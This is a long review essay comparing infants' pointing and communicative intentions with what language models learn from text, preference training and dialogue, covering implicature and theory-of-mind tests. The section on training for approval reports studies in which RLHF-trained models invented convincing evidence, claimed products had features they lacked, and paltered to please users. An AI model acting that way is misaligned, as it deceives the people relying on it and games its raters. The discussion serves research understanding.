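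This explains much of the 2004 study. The adult who shared attention also talked about the puppet, whereas the adult in the Event condition said nothing and the adult in the Face condition talked about something else. To find out which part of the reaction mattered, Southgate and colleagues suggest a test in which the adult smiles and looks back and forth between the object and the infant but says nothing. They predict that the infant would not be satisfied, because she would have learned nothing. If infants mainly want to share their interest, she should be satisfied.

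Infants in the 2006 study might likewise have wanted the adult to find the hole punch so that she would demonstrate it again. Liszkowski and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the actions were not very interesting and infants did not protest when they ended. Southgate and colleagues reply that infants most need adults to teach them puzzling actions with no obvious purpose. They also ask why infants do not point things out whenever an adult is ignorant of something. In a 2005 study by Onishi and Baillargeon, infants apparently knew that somebody had a false belief about where an object was, but they hardly ever pointed. Perhaps infants expect answers only from an adult who has been communicating with them. But helpful people also find it easier to speak up when already in a conversation, so the lack of pointing does not favour either account.

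The two sides also disagree about why infants point at an empty place. In *Pointing out new news, old news, and absent referents at 12 months*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) varied whether an adult was already attending to an event, such as a puppet appearing, when the infant pointed, and whether she reacted warmly or neutrally. After the puppet was gone, most infants pointed to where it had been, especially if the adult had missed it. Tomasello and colleagues take this as evidence that infants want the adult to think of something she cannot see. Southgate and colleagues think the infants were pointing at a puppet hidden behind the window. They also note that the puppet appeared just as the adult turned to one side, so infants may have thought she had made it appear and wanted her to do it again. It's less clear why they would then point more when she had missed it.

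Southgate and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a pointing infant is referring to something absent or something hidden. A puppet would perform in one place and then disappear behind a barrier. An infant who wants to refer to what is no longer there should point to where the puppet performed, while one who wants to refer to the hidden puppet should point at the barrier.

Southgate and colleagues also argue that infants who only wanted to share their excitement would point for anyone, including other infants, and they know of no documented case of infants pointing for each other. But another infant is unlikely to respond with interest either, so infants who want to share would also do better to point for adults. Stronger evidence against the sharing account is that infants did not correct an adult who misunderstood which object they meant and also seemed uninterested. Southgate and colleagues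 think the infants took her lack of interest as a refusal to answer, but infants who wanted to share their interest might also have given up on her.

They are also surprised that the pointing studies report so little about infants' faces and voices, since adults often use these to show why they are pointing. Liszkowski later argued in *Two sources of meaning in infant communication* (2014) that infants who cannot yet talk use both what has just happened and the way they perform a gesture to make themselves understood.

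Southgate and colleagues propose a result-seeking account in which the result is information. The infant must still get the adult to see which thing she is asking about, and they accept that she may have to consider what the adult knows. They disagree with Tomasello and colleagues mainly about whether infants are generous, but a person can want to be understood for selfish reasons.

Other explanations don't assume that infants understand mental states. Csibra and the psychologist György Gergely have argued that infants are prepared to learn from people who address them directly, and that this does not depend on first understanding other minds. Applied to pointing, this might mean that an infant simply expects a response about whatever she points at. Such an infant could pass the 2004 tests. To produce the 2008 result, she would also need to track which events an adult had watched, though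 she could do this without understanding what knowledge is. But once she got the response she wanted, she would have no reason to correct the adult for misunderstanding her.

### The happy accident

Suppose a child asks for a cup, and the adult thinks she asked for a spoon but hands her the cup by mistake. The child has what she wanted, but the adult has not understood her. She should be satisfied if she communicates only to get results, but should try to correct the adult if she also wants to be understood.

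Shwe and Markman (1997), in *Young Children's Appreciation of the Mental Impact of Their Communicative Signals*, used this idea to resolve an ambiguity in earlier research. Infants often repair a message that has failed, and some psychologists had taken this as evidence that they understand other minds. But an infant who repeats a request usually has not got what she asked for, so she may be trying to get the object and not to be understood. Shwe and Markman separated the two by varying independently whether an adult understood a 30-month-old's request and whether the child got what she wanted. The two accounts predict different behaviour in only one of the four resulting conditions:

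| The adult | The child | If she only wants the object | If she also wants to be understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| understands | gets the object | She stops. | She stops. |
| understands | does not get it | She keeps asking. | She may keep asking, but has nothing to clear up. |
| misunderstands | does not get it | She keeps asking. | She corrects the adult. |
| misunderstands | gets the object | She stops. | She corrects the adult. |

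The children clarified their requests more often when the adult misunderstood them than when she understood. They did so whether or not they got what they wanted, as we would expect if they wanted to be understood.

At 30 months, however, children have been talking for a year or more and may have learned from conversation that people correct misunderstandings. The results are therefore weak evidence about infants who are just beginning to speak. The four conditions also combine two ways a request can fail. An adult may understand the child but refuse to help, or may be willing to help but misunderstand her. A child who distinguishes these problems should respond to them differently, because explaining what she meant will not by itself persuade an adult who understood and refused.

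Grosse, Behne and colleagues (2010), in *Infants communicate in order to be understood*, used a new version of the experiment to test whether children aged 18, 24 and 30 months know that a request works only if the recipient both understands it and is willing to fulfil it. In one condition, called the happy accident, the adult misunderstood the request but handed over the right object anyway. Children in all three age groups repaired their requests after a misunderstanding, even when they already had the object. The behaviour that Shwe and Markman found at two and a half is therefore present a year earlier, when most children know few words.

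Young children sometimes keep signaling after they get the object they asked for, which is the best evidence that they want to be understood and don't just want the object. It also counts against the simplest learning account of pointing, since an infant who had learned only that certain signals bring certain objects would stop once the object arrived.

A defender of the result-seeking account could still explain the child's correction in two ways. An adult who thinks she has handed over the wrong thing may take it back, so the child might correct her to keep it. The child might also expect to need this adult's help again and want the next request to work. In both cases the child would be trying to make the adult understand, but only as a means to getting an object. Like the guest who asks for wine, the child would still have a communicative intention on Grice's analysis.

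Alternatively, the child may object to what the adult says or does rather than to the misunderstanding itself. An adult can show that she has misunderstood only by doing something that doesn't fit the request, such as naming the wrong object. Some children might correct a wrong name wherever they heard it. A useful control would have the adult use the wrong name while making clear that she knew what the child wanted.

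### A standard that one-year-olds may not meet

Tomasello and colleagues think that a recipient who fully understands a pointing gesture recognises that the pointer intends her to attend to something for a reason connected with their common ground "and wants us to know this together". The quoted words describe the communicative intention, and the authors admit it is unclear whether one-year-olds have this part when they point or interpret someone else's point. Adults show that they have communicative intentions when they deliberately hide them, as the guest with the empty glass does. Tomasello and colleagues expect children to understand this kind of concealment at around three or four.

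Tomasello and colleagues suggest that younger infants have a simpler, undifferentiated form of communicative intention. One reason is that infants make sure they have the adult's attention, make eye contact and direct their gestures to her. But any signal needs a receiver, and captive chimpanzees also point at food only when a human is present. They also argue that an infant who points at something the adult is already looking at may want her to know that he wants to communicate about it. Southgate and colleagues show that he may instead want to know more about it. The third reason is that children repair misunderstandings even when they have what they asked for. In 2007, Tomasello and colleagues had evidence of this only from 30-month-olds. Grosse and colleagues later extended it to 18 months, but neither study tested 12-month-olds.

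Southgate and colleagues explain why the pointing studies cannot show whether infants have communicative intentions. An infant who points at a lost hole punch to help an adult find it should be satisfied once she has found it, whether or not she realised that he was telling her where it was. To show that he had a communicative intention, an experimenter would have to give him what he wanted without this recognition, for example by having the adult find the hole punch by luck without noticing that he had pointed. An infant who only wanted her to have it would stop, while one who also wanted her to recognise his intention might point again. In the 2006 study, infants seldom kept pointing once the adult had the object, but she had usually found it by following their point, so they had no reason to think that she had missed the gesture.

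But someone who asks a question needs the listener to notice that she is asking. Southgate and colleagues therefore think their account more easily explains why infants want the adult to attend to both the object and them. If this account is right, infants with the more selfish motive may be closer to having a full communicative intention than infants who only want to help.

A child comes closer still when she corrects an adult who has misunderstood her request but happened to give her what she wanted. She seems to be trying to get the adult to recognise what she wants from them, which is the second condition in the version of Grice's definition that the philosopher Moore adopts. It is unclear whether she also wants them both to know that she wants this recognised. She might be just as happy if her mother quietly told the adult what she had asked for.

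Infants develop different communicative abilities at different ages, so researchers who compare language models with infants need to say which ability they mean. At 12 months, infants want an adult to attend to a particular thing, and they take account of what the adult has seen. By 18 months, they correct misunderstandings even when they have got what they wanted. They may not grasp the whole structure of a communicative intention until they are three or four, and a model that lacked this grasp might still have every ability that researchers have demonstrated in a one-year-old. But a correction is weaker evidence of wanting to be understood when it comes from a model, because the model has learned from an enormous number of texts in which people write things like "No, I meant the other one", whereas an 18-month-old has heard relatively few conversations and can say very little.

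## What training on human text and dialogue can teach

Language models learn from texts that record people's words, but not what those people were looking at or what they wanted from each other. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model cannot learn what people mean from any amount of such text.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, made up of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent it can be used to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The conventional meaning of the words helps but is rarely enough. If a guest says "It's cold in here", the host has to know that a window is open and guess that she wants it closed. A model trained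 only on form is given expressions without the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

Bender and Koller's "communicative intent" covers conveying information, making requests and socialising. This is closer to a social intention than to a communicative intention as defined earlier, because it does not require the speaker and listener to have mutual knowledge of what the speaker wants. A model could therefore learn meaning in their sense and still have no communicative intentions.

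"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. A doesn't notice while they chat about their days. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O cannot build one because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A takes this as praise because people who write English normally mean something by it. Then a bear chases A, who has only a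 few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but O has no idea what she wants.

The story depends on the premise that the messages give O no way to form and test guesses about what A and B intend. Bender and Koller make a concession that weakens this premise in another thought experiment, where a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub and then has to run a new one. They argue that it will fail because code does not show what programs do. But they grant that the collection includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what the code means. Ordinary writing contains something similar, since novels report what people say, why they say it and what their listeners do next. Experiments are needed to find out how much a learner can recover from such reports.

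Bender and Koller also argue that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, since people constantly have new things to say. This is true only if O never finds patterns that extend to new messages. In 2019 they gave A's plea to GPT-2, an early language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about the bear, so the example no longer shows where language models fail. Their success does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, because developers also train chatbots on ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other evidence.

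### Predicting a text by inferring its author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to think that text contains a good deal of evidence about writers' intentions. People write because of what they believe and want, and this affects which words they choose. A model will therefore predict their words better if it can infer what kind of author wrote them.

Let z stand for an author's state, meaning what she believes, what she wants and what she intends to convey. The probability of the next word is then:

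P(next | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(next | z, text)

For each state the author might be in, we multiply the probability of that state, given the text so far, by the probability that an author in that state would write the word next. We then add up the results.

Suppose, for example, that a restaurant review is equally likely to come from an author who wants to warn readers off and from one who wants to recommend the place. It begins "We waited an hour". The first author would begin like this with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.2. The probability that we are reading the first author is now:

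(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The review continues "and the soup was". The first author would write "cold" next with a probability of 0.6 and the second with a probability of 0.1, so the model should predict "cold" with this probability:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

A model that did not use the opening words would have predicted 0.35. Training reduces such errors, so over many reviews it favours a model that takes account of what authors want.

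The equation is a general rule of probability that holds whatever z stands for, so it does not prove that any model represents authors. A model could learn that "cold" often follows complaints about waiting without representing anyone's wish to warn. Andreas therefore tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including any contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its author believed. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles without telling it anything about who wrote them.

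The network nevertheless learned to tell the authors apart. Of the articles it generated, 31 per cent were consistent with the first kind of author, 33 per cent with the second and 36 per cent only with the third. A probe identified the author of a new article with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's activations partway through. When Andreas started the network in its average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89 per cent of the time.

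However, these authors have beliefs but are not trying to convey them to anyone, so the experiment shows how a model can infer what an author thinks but leaves open whether it can infer what she wants a reader to think. Real product reviews come closer to testing this, and Andreas describes an earlier network that learned from them to represent whether the reviewer was praising or criticising the product.

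Andreas also discusses a test in which language models answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, they answered truthfully about 38 per cent of the time. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained any facts about the questions. The models had apparently learned that some authors try to inform their readers and others don't, and they imitated whichever kind the prompt suggested. These were early models, but the result shows why a truthful answer from a base model is poor evidence that it intends to inform anyone.

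Andreas argues that the encyclopedia network as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. It can only be made to act like a particular author. So training on text can give a model some grasp of authors' intentions, which can guide what it writes, but this is different from the model having an intention towards the person reading its output.

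When the customer in the earlier example asks the shopping assistant for "the jacket", a good base model predicts what a cooperative assistant would write. It may represent that such an assistant would want to know which jacket she meant. The dialogues in its training data also show which remarks confuse people. But nobody reads the model's predictions during pretraining, so its training never depends on whether they would confuse a reader. Pretraining gives the model no reason to prevent confusion, because a puzzled reply is text to predict like any other.

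### Training for approval

Preference training is usually the first stage at which a person's reaction to the model's output affects its training. That reaction is a rater's approval, which can differ from a listener's understanding. A rater can approve of an answer she has misunderstood, or understand an answer and dislike it. She may also not be the listener, because raters often compare replies to questions that other people asked.

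Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard form of preference training. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using two reward models in separate runs. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed its two simplest tests. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

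Preference training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. When the model was trained with a reward model made for the task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. For programs, the share rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

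The first of these results now looks much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages off so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. So the model usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

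Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reward models, using the full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. It seems that a model trained for approval learns to give answers that merely sound right when it has no way to find the correct ones and its reward model does not separate the two. With the full passages available, the model in the new experiment mostly learned to answer correctly. They accept that training for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and think it has already done so in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback.

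Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, offer better evidence, because the model they studied had the information it needed. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In a simulated shop, a customer choosing among three products sees only their prices and asks an assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The researchers used 1,200 scenarios in three versions each, varying what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. They tested a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters before and after training it for immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

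| What the assistant knew | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The training does not seem to have made the model's beliefs about the facts less accurate. Liang and colleagues estimated these beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to the answers to multiple-choice questions. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, while an index near 1 means they are unrelated. Preference training raised the index by 0.285. But a model that had only learned to answer almost every customer with "yes" would also have a high index,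 so the result does not show that the model was working out how to please anyone.

Preference training also made the model palter, or say true things in order to mislead, more often. Someone selling a risky investment fund might palter by mentioning its strong past returns and leaving out the risks. After training, replies that contained paltering were nearly twice as harmful to people's decisions. Another language model identified the paltering, and in a separate check human raters often disagreed about what counted. The effect also depends on the setting, since paltering and three other kinds of misleading language became only about 8 to 10 per cent more frequent in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant.

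The assistant in the shop is in a similar position to the 12-month-olds who saw an adult searching for a hole punch, because it has information that the customer needs and cannot see for herself. The model correctly reported missing features 62 per cent of the time before preference training and 26 per cent of the time afterwards, so if it had a motive to inform, this training weakened that motive.

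The change fits the result-seeking account, with a satisfied customer as the result. It also fits the imitation account, because the model may have learned to imitate a more enthusiastic salesperson. Prompts can have a similar effect without retraining. When Liang and colleagues told several commercial models to represent both the user and an institution whose interests conflicted with the user's, the models made more misleading statements of every kind.

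None of this shows that the models lack communicative intentions, because liars can have such intentions too. A seller who misleads a customer with true statements even relies on her to expect cooperation, since the deception works only if she assumes he has mentioned whatever matters to her.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

Raters who score one reply at a time may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, even if the question would lead to a better answer later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. After each candidate reply, their system simulates how the conversation might continue. Another language model plays the user and pursues a goal, such as getting a particular article written. The reward for the reply is the average score of these simulated conversations, and the score of a conversation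 has three parts:

score = task success − length penalty + engagement

Task success measures how closely the final product matches a reference, such as whether the article resembles the original or the solution to a math problem is correct. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement on a scale from 0 to 1.

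Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters in this way. On the article-writing task, one version received an engagement rating of 92 per cent, double the base model's 46 per cent, and its articles were somewhat closer to the original articles. Prompting the base model to ask questions raised its rating to only 62 per cent, and it sometimes asked unnecessary ones. On mathematical problems, the same training raised accuracy from 11 to 16.5 per cent and shortened conversations by about 30 per cent. The researchers also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and needed 10.4 per cent less time.

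Training like this rewards a model for working out what the user wants. It is less clear whether it also rewards the model for being understood. We can test this with a case like the one in the infant experiments, where a misunderstanding still leads to the desired result. Suppose the assistant asks the user whether the conclusion of her article should keep the engaging tone of the introduction. She thinks it is asking about the length, says yes, and gets exactly the article she wanted. Clearing up the misunderstanding would not change the article, so task success would stay the same, but it would lengthen the conversation and normally increase the length penalty. Only a higher engagement rating could offset that penalty, and that rating does not measure whether the user understood.

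This scheme rewards being understood only when it improves the product or makes the conversation shorter or more engaging. The reward therefore favours result-seeking, but the model may not become a result-seeker, because training can produce any aim that leads to high scores in the training conversations. Users who understand the assistant's questions usually give more useful answers, so a model could learn to aim for their understanding even where this no longer helps. The imitation account also remains possible, because a model can raise its engagement rating by writing in an attentive manner. We can't determine from high scores alone which of these happened.

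Developers could reward understanding more directly by having the simulated user state, after each reply, what she took the assistant to mean. The assistant would earn a reward if she was right, regardless of what happened to the article. This would encourage the model to correct her misunderstandings even when the article turned out well by luck. But the reward would still not require her to recognise that the assistant wanted her to understand, which a full communicative intention involves. The simulated user is also played by a language model, which may misunderstand different things from a human user.

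### Communicating before learning words

Infants point things out to adults before they can say much. They then learn most of their words from people with whom they already communicate, so they have purposes for those words when they start to use them. A language model, by contrast, becomes fluent before anyone replies to it, and it encounters purposes only through the words of people who had them.

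Bender and Koller cite studies of children to argue that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone. In one study, toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object from a speaker who was attending to it with them, but not from one behind a screen. In another, infants learning English came to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after brief interactions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after watching Mandarin television. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it either. But these studies show what children need, and children hear far less language than a model receives in training. Models have since learned grammar and a great deal about usage without joint attention, so at least part of what children learn through interaction can also be learned without it.

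*Alignment is the solution, not the problem*, a talk given at a machine learning conference in 2026, explains the infant's order of learning by proposing that infants treat minds as the hidden causes of communicative behaviour and have, from the start, a drive to align their own representations with other people's. The first part resembles Andreas's account, in which a model infers a hidden author behind a text. But a base model lacks the drive. It infers an author only so far as this improves its predictions, and it has no reason to change what the author thinks or to be understood by her. The talk offers a theory of human development, so it does not tell us whether adding such a drive to a model would produce communicative intentions.

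Some researchers have built systems that learn symbols from more than text. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) considers a learner who overhears messages and sees what the listener does next. In the paper's example, a speaker knows where the goal is on a grid, and a listener has to reach it. The learner can't see the goal or the listener's starting point. Suppose the speaker sends the code 0011, and the listener moves right twice and then up once. If the grid is four-by-four and the listener wastes no moves, the goal must be in one of the two right-hand columns, above the bottom row. Further uses of the same code narrow the possibilities.

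This learner has some of the evidence that the octopus lacked, because it can check its guesses about a message against what people do. But Cope and McBurney also give it the rules of the game and build in the assumption that the speaker and listener are rational and cooperating toward the same goal. If the speaker wanted to send the listener the wrong way, the learner would misread the code. The learner also never sends a message itself, and it could learn a whole code without any intention to communicate.

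*From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a system in which two artificial agents learn shared words by talking to each other. The agents receive different, noisy observations of the same object, and neither can access the other's observations. The paper shows mathematically that having a common object makes the agents' private states statistically dependent. If the objects fall into categories, the category can serve as the meaning of a shared word. The agents arrive at such words by playing a naming game. One proposes a word that fits its own observation, and the other is more likely to accept it the better it fits what that agent has observed, compared with the word it currently uses. If the new word fits half as well as the old one, for example, the agent accepts it about half the time.

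In a test with 256 objects in four categories, agents that played this game recovered the categories better on average than agents in the comparison conditions. They did not copy a human vocabulary or receive a separate reward for agreeing. Interaction can thus give two systems words for things both have observed, which text alone did not give the octopus.

But the agents' attention is joint only in a limited sense. Both observe the same object, but neither has to be aware that the other does. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain how mutual awareness, shared goals or communicative intentions arise. An agent in the naming game proposes a word because it fits what the agent observes and accepts one by a fixed rule, so the pair can develop a common vocabulary without either trying to make the other understand. Infants, by contrast, seem to already want to be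 understood when they start using words.

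## Whether models work out what a speaker means

Suppose Ana asks Ben whether he enjoyed a film, and he replies, "The popcorn was good." He wants her to gather that he didn't enjoy it, though his words don't mean that. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without stating. Ana can work out the implicature by assuming that Ben is trying to answer her question. If he had liked the film, he would have said so, and he knows she would expect him to. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, which he can't do with the literal meaning of his words. Ben could do so by adding, "and so was the film".

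People often leave what they want unsaid when they write to a language model, so the model has to work it out. Researchers usually test whether it can by showing it a short exchange and asking it to choose among several interpretations.

### Implied meanings

Two studies from 2023 established the formats that later tests use. Ruis and colleagues gave models a question and an indirect reply, and asked whether the reply meant yes or no. Hu and colleagues compared models with people on short scenes that had several possible interpretations. Models fell furthest behind people on humour, irony and remarks that flout a conversational rule, such as Ben's irrelevant comment on the popcorn.

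Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, used both formats to test eight newer models in English and Mandarin. On English scenes written for the test, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97 per cent, while the older Llama-3.3-70B averaged 78 per cent. The researchers also wrote harder questions about dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and ten native speakers answered them too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

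| | Humour | Irony | Flouted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 |

Gemini did better than the native speakers in all three categories, but most of the other models did worse. The humour score is the least informative, because the correct answer was the show's own punchline. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes but kept the wording of the dialogue, so a model could have remembered the joke. They wrote the answers to the other questions themselves, so memory is a less likely explanation for those scores.

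The models' wrong answers were literal readings more often than people's were. The difference was greatest for irony in Chinese, where literal readings made up 76 per cent of the models' errors and 15 per cent of the native speakers'. Prompting the models to think about the speaker's mental state reduced the share of literal errors. But on the purpose-written scenes, the errors shifted towards other wrong interpretations, so a model can avoid the literal reading and still misinterpret the speaker.

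In the infant experiments, an adult always made the same gesture, and only what she had shared with the infant varied. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) similarly keep a question the same and vary its context. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a computer game, but when a panicked student asks her classmates, it suggests that she hasn't done hers. On 400 difficult items of this kind, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose people's agreed interpretation 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 62 per cent. Individual people averaged 88 per cent. However, Arai and Ren selected these items partly because people and models had disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary conversation.

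Some of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into a remark rather than taking it literally. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it as an insult, choosing the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself".

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a speaker cancels an implicature. In one example, Bo asks Aya whether he can help, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This implies that Bo could buy them. She then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now. The models had to judge, before and after the second remark, whether the implied belief was true.

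Models did worst on 50 items from recorded conversations. People recognised 78 per cent of these implicatures, the best model recognised 60 per cent, and the other leading models recognised fewer than half. People both recognised the implicature and revised their judgement after the cancellation in 72 per cent of cases, while the best model did both in 40 per cent.

These comparisons hold models to a stricter standard than people. People counted as recognising an implicature if they rated the implied belief above their own average rating, and half the items they rated contained a cancellation, which pulled that average down. A model had to judge the belief more likely true than false. For example, one speaker in the recordings says, "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home. A model could detect that implication but still judge it unlikely to be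 true, and would then be counted as missing the implicature.

The models' successes are also hard to interpret. Two models correctly judged every "not all" belief without seeing either the conversation or the sentence with "some" that implied it. Few things are true of all cases, so a model can get these right without working out what anyone meant.

A better measure is whether a model's confidence in a belief falls when the speaker cancels it, because this compares the model with itself. The best model passed this test on 84 per cent of the recorded items, not far below people's 92 per cent. But the test can underrate closed commercial models such as GPT-5.4, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated these models' confidence by asking each question ten times. A model that rejected the belief all ten times before the cancellation could not become less confident in it, so it would fail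 even if it understood the cancellation.

Whether models match people therefore depends on the model and the test. Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than native speakers on the sitcom dialogue, but people stayed ahead on the difficult questions that Arai and Ren selected. People recognised 91 per cent of the implicatures in Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' short written exchanges, while the best model recognised 81 per cent. How far models lag behind on recorded talk is less certain, since much of the apparent gap may come from how researchers measured it. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models come closer than smaller ones to interpreting messages as people do, but warned against taking this as fully human-like competence.

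### False beliefs and altered stories

A listener sometimes has to allow for a speaker's mistake. If a woman asks for the toy in the red box, unaware that somebody has swapped the toys, she wants the one now in the blue box. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe and want "theory of mind", and often test it with stories about false beliefs.

In one false-belief story, a character finds a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should think the bag contains chocolate. Someone who answers "popcorn" has confused what is true with what she believes. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new stories so that models could not have memorised them, and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In the same year, Strachan and colleagues gave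 GPT-4 a larger collection of tests, and it matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony and other non-literal language.

But new stories can still follow an old pattern, so in 2023 Ullman made small changes that reversed the right answer. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and the label no longer misleads her. GPT-3.5 passed the original tests but often failed the altered ones, for example by answering as if the label still determined what the character believed. A system would produce these results if it had learned only that characters in such stories believe the label, whereas a person who understood why the original answer was right would have no trouble with the change.

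De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations, because current models may have seen his versions in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models solved nearly all the stories based on five of the alterations. Claude earned 71 per cent of the available marks with reasoning turned on and 50 per cent with it off.

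In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label, which he then reads as "nike shoes". Claude, tested without reasoning, wrongly answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys in himself.

Almost every model still failed on two alterations. In a story based on one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. If the flower is on top of the suitcase, Adu will presumably see it as soon as he comes back, but the models answered that he would look on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task. GPT-5 got half marks on the other alteration and none on this one.

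De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The failure looks just as much like the one Ullman found, in which a model recognises a familiar kind of story and gives the usual answer. Asking the model whether a stranger who walked into the same room would see the flower could help decide between these explanations. A model that says yes can work out what is visible, so its mistake about Adu must come from the familiar plot.

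Other recent tests also show large differences between models. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a character has a false belief about which container holds an object. GPT-5 gave nearly 100 per cent probability to the container that matched her belief, even when it had information about the object's real location. The older GPT-4o was erratic, sometimes choosing the object's real location and sometimes whichever container now stood where the correct one had been.

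The early failures have mostly, but not entirely, disappeared. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may no longer make the mistake about the flower. Researchers also now give less weight to success on the standard stories. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) treats such success as no longer sufficient and concentrates on harder tests.

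### Choosing an action that fits a belief

A model could answer questions about beliefs correctly but ignore those beliefs when it had to act. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested this with 200 simulated scenes in which a model plays both characters. The last remark in each scene is ambiguous, and the listener must choose one of four actions.

In one scene, the speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" The researchers varied who knew that the handle was broken:

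- If only the listener knows, she should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open.
- If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it.
- If both know, and the listener also knows that the speaker knows, she should take the question literally, as asking whether the window can still be opened.

The model often chose actions that did not fit the scene. Its accuracy was low for every kind of remark, including indirect requests, threats and sarcasm. Telling the listener explicitly what the speaker believed made no clear difference. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that apparent theory of mind in earlier studies may come from shallow statistical associations.

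The result supports a narrower conclusion. The abstract names GPT-4, but the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, in November 2024. They did not report how people would choose between the same actions, and some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, if both people know the handle is broken, "Can you open the window?" might still be a request to force it.

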